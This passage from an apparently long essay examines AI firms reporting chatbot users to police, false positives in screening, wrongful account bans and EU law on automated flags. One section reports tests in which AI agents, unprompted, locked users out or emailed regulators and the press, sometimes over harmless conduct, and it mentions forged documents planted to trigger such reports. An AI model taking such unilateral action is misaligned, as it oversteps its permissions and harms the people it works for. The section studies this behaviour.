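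The police had information that OpenAI lacked. Officers had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, according to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026). Violent fantasies typed into a chatbot are weak evidence on their own, but much more worrying when they come from a home with that history. This is a good argument for companies to report users before they are sure of the danger, because the police can combine the report with their own records. The argument holds only if the police check those records before they visit the user, and if there are few enough reports to make that possible. We can't know whether a warning in June would have prevented an attack the following February.

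The ban achieved little. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named the suspect.

### What OpenAI and the government changed

Two weeks after the shooting, Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa and were "disappointed" by the meeting. The company then wrote to them that it had loosened its criteria for referring accounts to police "several months ago" and would report the June 2025 account if it found it today, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed but got no answer. If OpenAI changed them before the shooting, it could have rechecked the accounts it had already banned, which the government later asked it to do.

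OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to better detect banned users who return. Justice minister Sean Fraser threatened legislation if the company did not change quickly, and AI minister Evan Solomon complained that he had not seen a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. In September, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

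OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly for not alerting the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including the number of referrals in each country or any error rates.

In October 2026 OpenAI added a milder, automatic response. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. A novelist is barely harmed by losing a chat about a murder scene, so ending a chat requires less evidence than reporting someone to the police. But someone close to violence may move to another chatbot.

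### How lawsuits lower the threshold

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province wants OpenAI to release the chat logs and pay for rebuilding the school and for mental health care, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, citing a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

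Such suits can force companies to take warnings seriously, and may reveal facts that the companies would rather keep private. Like the fines in the REPORT Act, they also add to the legal pressure to report users, while there is little legal pressure to avoid mistaken reports. After an attack, the victims are known and the ignored flag is in the company's records. A person reported by mistake may never learn why the police came, and would have a much smaller loss to sue over.

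Under the decision rule from the previous section, a company that counts only its own costs would report people who are very unlikely to attack. Suppose an attack it failed to report would cost it $50 million in damages, and a mistaken report would cost it $500 in staff time. It would then report anyone with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking. If it also had to pay $50,000 for the harm to each innocent person it reported, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 1,000.

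Lowering the threshold for reporting users finds more attackers, but produces more false positives for each additional attacker found. In a hypothetical example, reviewers give 100 users in a quarter a very high risk rating, and 30% of them would attack someone. Another 1,000 users get a high rating, with a 3% chance each, and 10,000 get a moderate rating, with a 0.3% chance each.

| Who gets reported | Real attackers | Innocent people | Precision |
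|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Very high ratings only | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| High ratings too | 60 | 1,040 | 5% |
| Moderate ratings too | 90 | 11,010 | 0.8% |

Each step finds another 30 attackers. The last step also adds nearly 10,000 innocent people, or more than 300 for each additional attacker. That might be acceptable if the police only checked their own records and closed the file. Searching 10,000 homes would be a disaster, and it would leave the police less time for the 90 attackers.

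Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, predicted in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) that stricter reporting would catch more innocent users. He pointed to parents whom companies had reported for photographing their child in the bath. He said any such system needs a threshold for deciding whether someone is serious, role-playing or describing a fantasy. OpenAI has said that it also weighs privacy and the distress that an unwarranted police visit can cause users and their families. When a company is sued over a shooting, the court does not have to hear from those families.

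### Arrests after a report

On 26 September 2026 a woman in Lee County, Florida, told Claude that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, according to an arrest report described by Tom's Hardware. A message the next day allegedly mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, and a reviewer judged the threat credible and reported it to the authorities, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*. Deputies detained her at home without incident. Tom's Hardware checked court records, which list a felony charge, dated 30 September, of making a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism.

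She told investigators she used Claude as a diary and reportedly denied any intention of carrying out an attack, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*. Nothing public so far shows that the flag was false. The reviewer may have been right to see a credible written threat, whatever she intended. Only her actions could have shown whether she would attack, and she was arrested before they could.

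The charge also raises the question of whether Florida's law covers chatbot conversations. The law applies to threats that someone sends or posts in a way that lets another person view them, so a paper diary kept in a drawer would probably not qualify. A chatbot conversation may qualify partly because the company's staff can read it, in which case the company's screening would help make the conversation an offence.

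Doubt about a report can persist even after an arrest, as in a case in Brazil. A 36-year-old farmer exchanged messages with ChatGPT for about two months that the police say included plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and police arrested him on 19 June 2026, a day before his alleged deadline for the killing. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope. The head of the state's cybercrime police said officers had confirmed everything the platform reported, according to a BBC article published in Turkish as *ChatGPT'ye oğlunu öldürmek istediğini söyledi ve tutuklandı*.

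A judge could hardly ignore such a warning, but the man spent 54 days in custody without a charge and was released because the investigation had taken too long. He denies wanting to hurt his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. When he was released, the police were still examining his phone to find out whether he had contacted a hired killer, as he had told ChatGPT. The lawyer also objects that OpenAI passed on only the man's messages and left out ChatGPT's replies. This omission is serious because the replies can show whether the chatbot was helping the user write a story or steering him towards violence. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports that experts want courts to consider the whole conversation.

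OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI for talking about killing his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to charges including written threats to kill and received eight years' probation. In San Francisco, Anthropic told the police about a user who threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle. The police did not arrest or charge the user. These cases reached the news, but a report that led only to police talking to someone at their door probably would not.

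### Agents that send the report themselves

In all these cases, a person at the company decided to call the police. An AI agent able to send email can skip that step. Anthropic found this when it tested Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in May 2025, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025).

The testers put the model in invented workplaces where its users were doing something seriously wrong. They gave it access to a command line and instructions such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". Under those conditions, it frequently took drastic steps, locking users out of systems or emailing the press and the police. In one test, it worked for a fictitious drug company and found apparent evidence that managers were falsifying clinical trial results. Without being asked, it wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration to report them.

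Anthropic noted that earlier models had done this too, though less readily. After a public outcry, Sam Bowman, one of its researchers, said the behaviour required unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions, so ordinary Claude users were not at risk. But companies do give agents broad access to their files and email, and an employer could plausibly tell an agent to show initiative.

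In 2025 the programmer Theo Browne turned the idea into a public test called SnitchBench. It gives models similar files about a faked drug trial and counts how often they contact the government or the media. Browne varied the instructions (tame or bold) and the tools (email or a command line) to show the effect of each. Models from several companies sent such reports, not only Claude.

Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, used a wider range of staged misconduct and tried to make it realistic. The rate of reporting varied greatly between model families. Agents reported substantially more often when told to act morally. They reported less often when given a more complex task, or when given more tools and a detailed workflow, which gave them obvious alternatives to writing to a regulator. How often an agent reports people therefore depends heavily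 on its setup, so a single percentage for a model means little.

The misconduct in these tests is real within the story, so they mostly measure recall and show little about false positives. If serious fraud is rare in the work companies give to agents, even a low false positive rate could make most of the agents' reports wrong.

Anthropic came closer to measuring such mistakes in October 2025, when it used an automated auditing tool to test 14 models. The models sometimes tried to report invented companies even when the companies were doing something plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water in the sea. Anthropic suggested that the models were following the pattern of a whistleblowing story more than weighing the harm.

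An agent used at work would often have worse evidence than the agents in these tests. It may see half of an email thread, a draft that a lawyer later corrected or a file made for a training exercise. Someone could also plant forged documents where a rival's agent would read them, in order to harm the rival. A human employee with the same suspicion can ask a colleague, wait a week and answer investigators' questions afterwards. If an agent's report turns out to be false, it is unclear whether responsibility should fall on the developer, the company that wrote the instructions or the employee who assigned the task.

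There is still a case for letting agents report. Falsified trial data can kill patients, and employees who know about it may stay silent for fear of losing their jobs. An agent that notices the fraud and keeps formatting the tables helps to hide it. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says unauthorised reporting of severe misconduct could be right in principle once an AI has exhausted other options. For now, though, Anthropic wants Claude to rule it out in practice because, it says, Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

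An agent that is barred from contacting authorities on its own can still tell the user what looks wrong and refuse to continue. A company can also give it a named person to write to, such as a compliance officer, who can read the rest of the email thread before anyone contacts a regulator. That helps little if the compliance officer is part of the fraud.

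## Finding and correcting wrong actions

Errors in preventive action are hard to detect, because the predicted harm is absent whether the action prevented it or it was never going to occur. Police in Brazil arrested a farmer who had talked to ChatGPT about killing his son, and no killing took place. That would have been true whether he intended to kill his son or was only talking nonsense to a chatbot.

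### Outcomes nobody sees

The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which finds out whether a customer repays only if it makes the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail, where a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have come to court. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) considers a child protection hotline, where staff see certain outcomes only if they decide to look into a call.

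| Decision | Outcome observed for | Never observed |
|---|---|---|
| Bank makes or refuses a loan | People who got the loan | Whether the others would have repaid |
| Judge releases or detains a defendant | People released | Whether the others would have offended |
| Hotline investigates a call or drops it | Families investigated | What staff would have found in the others |
| Reviewer reads only flagged messages | Flagged messages | Threats in the unread ones |
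| Police stop a suspect or leave them alone | People left alone | Whether the others would have attacked |

Screening with preventive action has the last two gaps at once, so it hides both missed threats and false positives.

Suppose software flags 1,000 people, police stop 800 of them, and 10 of the other 200 go on to attack. The police presumably stopped the people who worried them most, so we can't assume that about 5% of the 800 would also have attacked, as we could if they had been chosen at random. Anywhere from none to all of the 800 might have attacked, which puts the precision of the flags between 1% and 81%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this problem formally. If the people deciding know things that aren't in the data, the data generally give only a range. Getting a single figure requires assuming that, among people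 with the same recorded details, whom the police stopped was unrelated to who was dangerous.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops a way to narrow the range by comparing decision-makers. Suppose two reviewers are each randomly assigned 1,000 flagged people. The strict reviewer stops 900, and one of the remaining 100 attacks. The lenient reviewer stops 500, and five of the remaining 500 attack. If the lenient reviewer spares everyone the strict one would, the strict reviewer's 400 extra stops prevent about four attacks, so about 99% of those stops fall on innocent people. The comparison can't show how many of the 500 people both reviewers would stop are innocent.

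Other researchers fill in the missing outcomes with expert opinion. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment prevented anyone from observing whether they would have recovered, and keeps those cases separate from cases with known outcomes. Doctors have watched many similar patients recover or die, but few investigators have seen many would-be attackers left alone. If the investigators have all read the same machine score, their agreement may also only reflect automation bias.

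The action can also change the outcome, a problem that *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes from selective labels. A police visit may frighten someone out of a plan or make an angry person angrier, so what that person does afterwards is poor evidence of what they would have done without the visit.

### How one flag leads to another

Suppose an innocent message has a 0.1% chance of looking suspicious to an analyst. If the analyst reads ten messages from someone who has never attracted attention, the chance that at least one looks suspicious is 1%. If an earlier flag leads the analyst to read 1,000 of a person's messages, the chance is 63%. If one does look suspicious, a second flag goes on that person's record. If developers train the next model on such records, it will learn to flag similar people.

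The research that measures this kind of feedback is about street policing, and its results may not carry over to communications. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled software that sends one officer to one of two areas each day. They represented its records as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each area. The software draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. An area can therefore gain balls only on days the officer visits it.

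If 10% of visits to one area find a crime and 11% of visits to the other do, the software eventually sends the officer to the second area almost every time. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split depends on the starting balls and luck, so it never reliably shows that the areas are the same. Sending the officer to a random area each day would reveal the true rates.

Crime reports from residents weaken the loop, because they come in no matter where the officer is. In this example, the area with the 11% rate has 52.4% of the crime. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, it would get 53.6% of the visits if residents' reports had the same weight as officers' discoveries. It would get 62% if residents' reports had a tenth of the total weight, and 91% if they had a hundredth. Private messages are probably close to the last case, because hardly anyone but the recipient can report what is in them.

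Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore with real crime records. The predictive software PredPol was more accurate than the older method of patrolling known hot spots and, on average, spread officers more fairly. But the gap between neighbourhoods grew in every PredPol scenario, and in three-quarters of the scenarios that used recent hot spots. The bias drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used records of aggravated assault, and in most scenarios towards White ones when it used all crimes.

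These are simulations. Semsar and colleagues also cite a randomised field trial that found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between days when software chose the patrol areas and days when analysts did. The trial did not examine whether long use of the software changed where police patrolled, as a feedback loop would.

The best field evidence on a list of people comes from Chicago, where police drew up a list in 2013 of 426 people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. They used a model that counted how often police had arrested someone together with a person who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a person. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Listed people were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but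 they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers used the list to find leads for closing cases.

The rise in arrests looks like feedback, since being arrested with someone else can raise both people's scores. However, according to a passage quoted by Statewatch (2016), arrests rose "regardless of the increased contact" with police, so closer watching alone does not explain the rise. A student thesis, *Patrolling the Future* (2020), found that people eligible for Chicago's list were 2.07 times as likely as similar people to be found not guilty of all charges. That suggests police brought weaker cases against them, though people with earlier drug arrests accounted for the result.

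### What appeals reveal

An appeal is often the only point at which someone outside the system can supply the missing context. The European Commission's report on message scanning gives these figures for EU users:

| Company and year | Appeals | Restored | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta, 2023 | 254,500 items | 11,600 | 4.6% |
| Meta, 2024 | 76,900 items | 1,800 | 2.3% |
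| Google, 2023 | 297 | 10 | 3.4% |
| Google, 2024 | 216 | 19 | 8.8% |
| Yubo, 2023 | 1,159 | about 50 | 4.3% |
| Yubo, 2024 | 31 | 0 | 0% |

Neither of Meta's percentages is an error rate. People who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal, which would make mistakes more common among appealed decisions than among all decisions. But some innocent people don't appeal because they are ashamed or don't expect an answer.

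Meta also judges the appeals itself. If it wrongly rejects one, the statistics count the original decision as correct. Its published error rate counts only restored items, so Meta could lower that rate by rejecting more appeals. The fall from 4.6% to 2.3% could mean that Meta made fewer mistakes or that its reviewers became harder to persuade.

Google's figures suggest that appeals uncover problems that the first check misses. Google restored 19 accounts in 2024, equal to nearly 4% of the 503 it reported that year, although it may have suspended some of the 19 before 2024. By comparison, its reviewers had failed to confirm only 0.54% of hash matches. A restored account is not necessarily a false positive, since Google may have decided only that closing it was too harsh.

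### The two fathers Google reported

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals, and a nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video consultation. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) calls him Mark. His phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier for previously unknown abuse images flagged them. Under Google's procedure, an employee would then have reviewed them and confirmed the flag.

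Two days after he took the photos, Google disabled his account. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and pictures. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his phone number and could not get the security codes he needed to sign in elsewhere. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google refused within days and gave no reason.

San Francisco police obtained warrants for Mark's searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred" and tried to tell him, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December. He sent Google the police report and appealed again, without success.

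A father in Houston, whom the newspaper calls Cassio, had the same experience one day after Mark. A paediatrician had asked for the pictures. Police cleared him after he showed a detective his messages with the doctor's office, but he did not get his account back either. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says the timing could be a coincidence or a sign of a fault in Google's software or review that month.

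Google stood by both decisions. Its head of child safety operations, Claire Lilley, said that reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos, and that a search of his account had found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could not remember the video and could no longer watch it, but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning.

Google's decision to flag Mark's photos is easy to defend. The reporter saw the photos and found the decision understandable, because they were explicit and nothing in them showed why he had taken them. Google's decision to keep his account closed once it had the explanation and the police report is much harder to defend. US law required Google to report what its staff took for abuse, but not to keep the account closed. Google also made the review less fair by searching the whole account for further material, and searching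 years of someone's recorded calls would have the same effect.

NCMEC reported that in 2021 it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims. That total included the two boys, so the error was counted as a success.

### What Google has changed

In *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, Jasper (2022) promised that Google would give more detailed reasons for suspensions and let users submit documents from the police or independent professionals. Mark had already sent a police report, so the promise to accept documents mattered only if reviewers gave them more weight.

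A case from the following year suggests that the first change was easier than the second. The NZ Herald reported that Jennifer Watkins, an Australian mother, lost her Google accounts after her seven-year-old son uploaded a video of his bottom on a dare. This time Google named child exploitation as the reason. Watkins explained from the start what had happened, but her appeals failed for more than a month. Google restored the account a day after a New York Times reporter asked about it, and said it understood that nobody had uploaded the video maliciously.

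Under its current policy, Google has a person review all newly identified abuse material before it acts. It may then show a warning, restrict some services or disable the account, depending on the severity. Users can appeal twice. The milder penalties would have suited the Watkins case. Someone who loses the whole account may still be unable to download their data, according to Google's *Your account is disabled*. Google publishes how many accounts it has acted on (360,375 in one reporting period), but not how many of those actions it reversed.

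Complaints have continued. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes dozens of users who say Google disabled their accounts over harmless family pictures, including a freelancer who had backed up 6,000 photos of a niece and nephews. The evidence is mostly unverified Reddit posts.

### The bans at Meta

Since 2025, Facebook and Instagram users in several countries have complained that Meta wrongly banned them for child sexual exploitation. TechRound reports that more than 500 people contacted the BBC, and The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans* reports that more than 36,000 signed a petition. WRTV's *Indy restaurant owner says Meta wrongfully accused her of child exploitation* found similar complaints in US Federal Trade Commission files, including some from Taiwan.

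The harm from a wrongful shutdown can extend beyond the account. WSB-TV's *2 moms say Meta wrongly shut down their Facebook, Instagram* reports that an Atlanta woman lost her own pages and her teenage daughter's. Knowles (2026), in *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'*, reports that a mother near Chicago could no longer reach a support group for her daughter's diabetes.

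Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had wrongly removed some Facebook Groups, but denied a wider problem. The complaints don't show whether there was one, because people whose accounts were rightly removed can also sign petitions. Meta also removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised content involving children, so even a very low error rate would produce thousands of angry users. Meta's decision to restore several accounts after journalists asked about them is more telling. Like Google in the Watkins case, it could evidently recognise some of these mistakes, but its ordinary appeals had not led it to do so.

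### Random audits

An audit of randomly chosen flags measures precision, which can turn out to be low. In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn's software matched files from 75 EU accounts with known abuse material, but manual review confirmed only 31 of the cases, according to Mullin. Google told the European Commission that it monitors precision and recall. Google and Yubo also check their reviewers' verdicts.

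To find missed threats, auditors must also read unflagged messages. If one message in 10,000 is a threat, they need a random sample of about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours spent almost entirely on innocent people's private conversations. Taking more of the sample from just below the threshold finds misses faster, but is more likely to miss threats that the software scored as harmless.

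Neither kind of audit shows whether a flagged person would have acted without intervention. To find out, an operator has to leave some flagged people alone at random, much as the officer in Ensign and colleagues' paper would visit areas at random. If each round produces 1,000 flags with a precision of 1%, leaving 5% of those people alone would let through one real threat every two rounds on average. A platform could accept that risk for suspected spammers, but for suspected bombers it could only vary the milder measures, such as how soon an officer calls.

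### Delay, notice and independent appeal

A reversible measure leaves time to discover a mistake. If Google had stopped Mark from sharing pictures but left his email and phone working, the detective could have reached him within weeks. But a guilty user would also have kept those services for longer and could have used them to warn others. Copying the account first would at least preserve the evidence.

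Notice lets the affected person supply facts that reviewers lack, such as a doctor's request. But it also alerts offenders, so Jasper promised that Google would give fuller reasons only when doing so would not endanger children or interfere with an investigation. Delayed notice is a reasonable compromise if someone sets a date for it. In Mark's case, San Francisco police told him about their search after ten months.

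An appeal to someone independent can catch errors that a company does not want to admit. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta funds, can overrule the company's decisions on individual posts, but it hears very few cases. EU users could also complain to a court, but no company reported any such complaints for 2023 or 2024. Independent review also reduces privacy, because more strangers have to see the disputed family photos or private messages.

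### Logs, published counts and automatic suspension

Logs record what the software flagged, who approved the action and on what evidence. They can reveal a reviewer who approves every flag, or a fault that affected many people on the same day. But logs of flagged messages are themselves sensitive, so operators delete them, sometimes before anyone knows to ask for them. Meta told the European Commission that it keeps data on appeals for 195 days. If someone waited as long as Mark did for a letter from the police, that data would already be deleted.

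The EU rules on message scanning require companies to publish error counts, which let outsiders compare companies and notice sudden changes. Intelligence agencies object that publishing such figures helps their targets work out what escapes detection. This is a stronger reason to hide selectors and thresholds than to hide how many innocent people an agency acted against.

The last safeguard is to suspend a system automatically when its errors exceed a limit. Felten proposed a similar check, in which a judge could halt a search that had too many false positives. Suppose auditors check 100 random flags a day and the system is suspended if more than 10 are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, it will be suspended needlessly about once every three months. If the rate jumps to 20%, it will almost certainly be suspended the same day. Like human review, this works only for flags that someone can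 quickly prove right or wrong.

Attackers could also exploit suspension by sending thousands of innocent messages that look like threats until the system shuts down. An operator can reduce this risk by suspending only the automatic action, so that the software still flags messages and people decide what to do about them.

Limiting the number of actions is cruder, but it works before anyone has measured an error. Meta has an alert that sends unusually large clusters of flags to reviewers. A similar limit on lockouts per hour could have cut short Microsoft's mistaken lockouts in April 2025, but it would also slow the response to a real theft of thousands of passwords.

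## What the law requires before anyone acts on a flag

European law generally forbids authorities from taking serious action against someone based only on a machine's output. The United States has no such general rule. Neither European nor US law limits how many flags may be wrong.

### The rulings of the EU's top court

A 2015 French law allowed the country's intelligence services to run algorithms on phone and internet companies' networks to look for connections that might reveal a terrorist threat. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net challenged the law, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on it in October 2020.

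The court forbade automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data unless the country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. A court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, must be able to check that such a threat exists. The criteria used in the analysis must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory.

Automated analysis always makes some errors, so a person must re-examine each positive result before the state takes any measure that harms the flagged individual. The court gave the example of collecting someone's traffic and location data in real time. An agency therefore needs human review before watching a flagged person more closely, not just before arresting them.

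The second ruling, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), concerns air travel. Airlines must send the police a record of each booking on flights into and out of the EU, including names, itineraries, payment details and baggage. A special unit in each country compares these records with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out suspicious travel. The court upheld the EU law behind the system but interpreted it narrowly. According to the court's own summary, CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), national authorities may not:

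- screen all flights within the EU, unless they face a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat
- use the records to fight ordinary crime or illegal immigration
- compare them with any databases except those of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have under alert
- keep every passenger's record for five years (after six months, they need objective evidence of a risk)
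- use self-learning systems that change their own criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review.

The court gave two reasons for restricting self-learning systems. Because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to find out why a program had flagged someone, which would make human review pointless. Passengers could also lose an effective way to challenge the result in court. A classifier that developers train once and then freeze does not change its own criteria, so it may fall outside the wording of the ban. But it can be just as opaque, so both reasons still apply.

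Under the judgment, a person at the unit must examine every match individually, follow objective criteria and keep records. The unit may pass a match to the police only if this review leaves a reasonable suspicion, and the police must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. The criteria must cover exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. A passenger who faces a measure must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage.

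In April 2024 the court became less strict about stored data, letting the French authorities identify suspected internet pirates from their IP addresses. *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* (eucrim) calls this a partial departure from the court's earlier approach. Software alone still cannot carry out the independent review that some cases require before the authorities link a name to what the person downloaded.

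### Does human review rescue passenger screening?

In its 2022 judgment, the CJEU relied heavily on human review because the software was so often wrong. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers rejected the matches for at least five out of six people the software had identified. The court held that these errors limited the system's suitability but did not make it unsuitable, since the system had already found some dangerous passengers. Its suitability depended essentially on the human review working properly.

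An error rate of five in six is not enough to show that the screening was unsuitable, though EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* argues that it should have been. A precision of one in six is higher than most in this field, and it could be acceptable if a wrong match brought the passenger only a few minutes of an official's attention.

Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023) points out that the court never explained how many false positives would make the system disproportionate. The court also did not address the base rate fallacy, although someone had raised it at the hearing.

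*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) cites an estimate that the travel surveillance system would produce 500,000 false positives a year in the EU even if it were 99.9% accurate. That implies there are about 500 million passengers a year and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000. If 5,000 of the passengers were terrorists or serious criminals and the software caught every one, only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

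Half a million flags a year is about 1,370 a day. At five minutes each, 15 reviewers on duty could handle them all. The base rate would make human review impossible for 10 billion messages a day, but it doesn't here. However, reviewers can establish only so much in five minutes. They can quickly see that a passenger who shares a wanted man's name has a different date of birth. But if the software flags someone for paying cash for a last-minute flight with no luggage, reviewers can't tell from the booking whether that person is a smuggler or is going to a funeral.

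German figures indicate that the assumed error rate of 0.1% was realistic, at least for database matching. *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025*, a parliamentary question in the Bundestag, reports that the authorities processed 548 million records on about 153 million passengers in 2024. The databases produced 207,409 technical matches, and staff passed about 90,000 of them to the border authorities. If each match concerned a different passenger, the software wrongly matched about 117,000 people, or 0.08% of passengers.

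| Germany | Matches with databases | Left after human review | Share that survived |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 441,608 | 87,845 | 20% |
| 2024 | 207,409 | about 90,000 | 43% |

The 2022 figures come from an earlier question in the Bundestag. Between those years the number of records rose by almost 30% and the number of matches fell by half, but about the same number of matches survived review. That suggests the matching became more precise, although less strict review would have produced the same pattern.

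A flag can survive review even if the person is not dangerous. The 2022 question treats all 87,845 as true positives, but the police alerts behind them also covered witnesses, possible victims and people to whom Germany refuses entry. Wernick and colleagues note that the court never defined a true positive. The system's precision therefore depends on whether it is meant to find terrorists or anyone of interest to the police.

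The results after the border check look much worse. Statewatch's *EU member states want to expand police surveillance of travel* reports that German police made 1,525 arrests in 2024 and searched more than 67,000 flagged people without taking further action, or about 44 such searches for every arrest. A search can be useful without an arrest, for example if it confirms where a wanted person is travelling, but it is much more intrusive than an official reading a booking. These people had apparently already been through the human review on which the court relied.

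Austria initially confirmed an even smaller share of its matches. epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR* reports that Austria had about 490 matches a day in the first months of 2019 but only 51 confirmed ones in the whole period, or fewer than one in 700. Countries may count confirmed matches differently, so the lower rate doesn't prove that Austria's software was worse than Germany's.

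Statewatch reports that, according to an EU data protection body, most member states had done nothing to comply with the judgment. Governments are meanwhile discussing whether to extend screening to ships, long-distance trains and buses.

### How many errors the public would accept

Wernick and colleagues asked the question the court left open. In April 2023 a polling company surveyed 1,550 adults chosen to represent Finland's population. It randomly assigned about half of them to questions about air travel and the rest to the same questions about ferries.

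Each respondent read that software had screened 200 passengers and flagged some of them. The police had then checked the flagged passengers' personal information and sorted them into criminals and false alarms. The number of false alarms varied at random from 1 to 30 and the number of criminals from 0 to 4. Respondents then chose between catching criminals, even if that meant more false alarms, and protecting innocent people's privacy, even if that meant fewer alerts.

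Respondents chose between security and privacy and did not have to name an acceptable error rate. If someone who saw 10 false alarms chose security, the researchers inferred that this person would accept more than 10, and if the person chose privacy, fewer than 10. They then used a regression to estimate the number at which the average respondent would switch from security to privacy.

| | False alarms accepted per 200 passengers | False positive rate |
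|---|---:|---:|
| Air travel, everyone | 25.8 | 12.9% |
| Air travel, women | 29.4 | 14.7% |
| Air travel, men | 22.9 | 11.4% |
| Sea travel, everyone | 22.1 | 11.1% |
| Sea travel, women | 24.9 | 12.5% |
| Sea travel, men | 19.4 | 9.7% |

The paper's introduction gives the acceptable rates as 14.7% for air travel and 9.7% for sea travel, but those figures cover only women asked about flying and men asked about ferries. Among all respondents, the rates were 12.9% for air and 11.1% for sea, a much smaller but still statistically significant difference.

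Even the lowest of these rates is about 100 times the 0.1% used to estimate 500,000 false positives. The researchers calculate that the rate for air travel would require about 140,000 manual checks a day across the EU, and they doubt the system could cope. At five minutes each, the checks would take about 1,460 reviewers on duty, which governments could afford. The bigger problem is that the police would look into the private lives of about 51 million innocent people a year.

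The survey is weak evidence that the public would agree to this. No respondent saw more than 30 false alarms, so an estimate of 29.4 is close to the most the survey could measure. The story contained up to four criminals per 200 passengers, far more than on a real flight, and the police in it always cleared the innocent. The researchers add that Finns have unusually high trust in their police, and that people may accept privacy violations they expect to happen to someone else.

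The number of criminals caught made no significant difference to people's willingness to accept false alarms, which was about the same when the screening had found nobody as when it had found four criminals. They seem to have answered a general question about security and privacy without considering precision. Critics found much the same omission in the judgment.

### General rules on automated decisions

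The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies and most public bodies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Closing someone's main email account could well count as such a decision, but holding a message for ten minutes would not.

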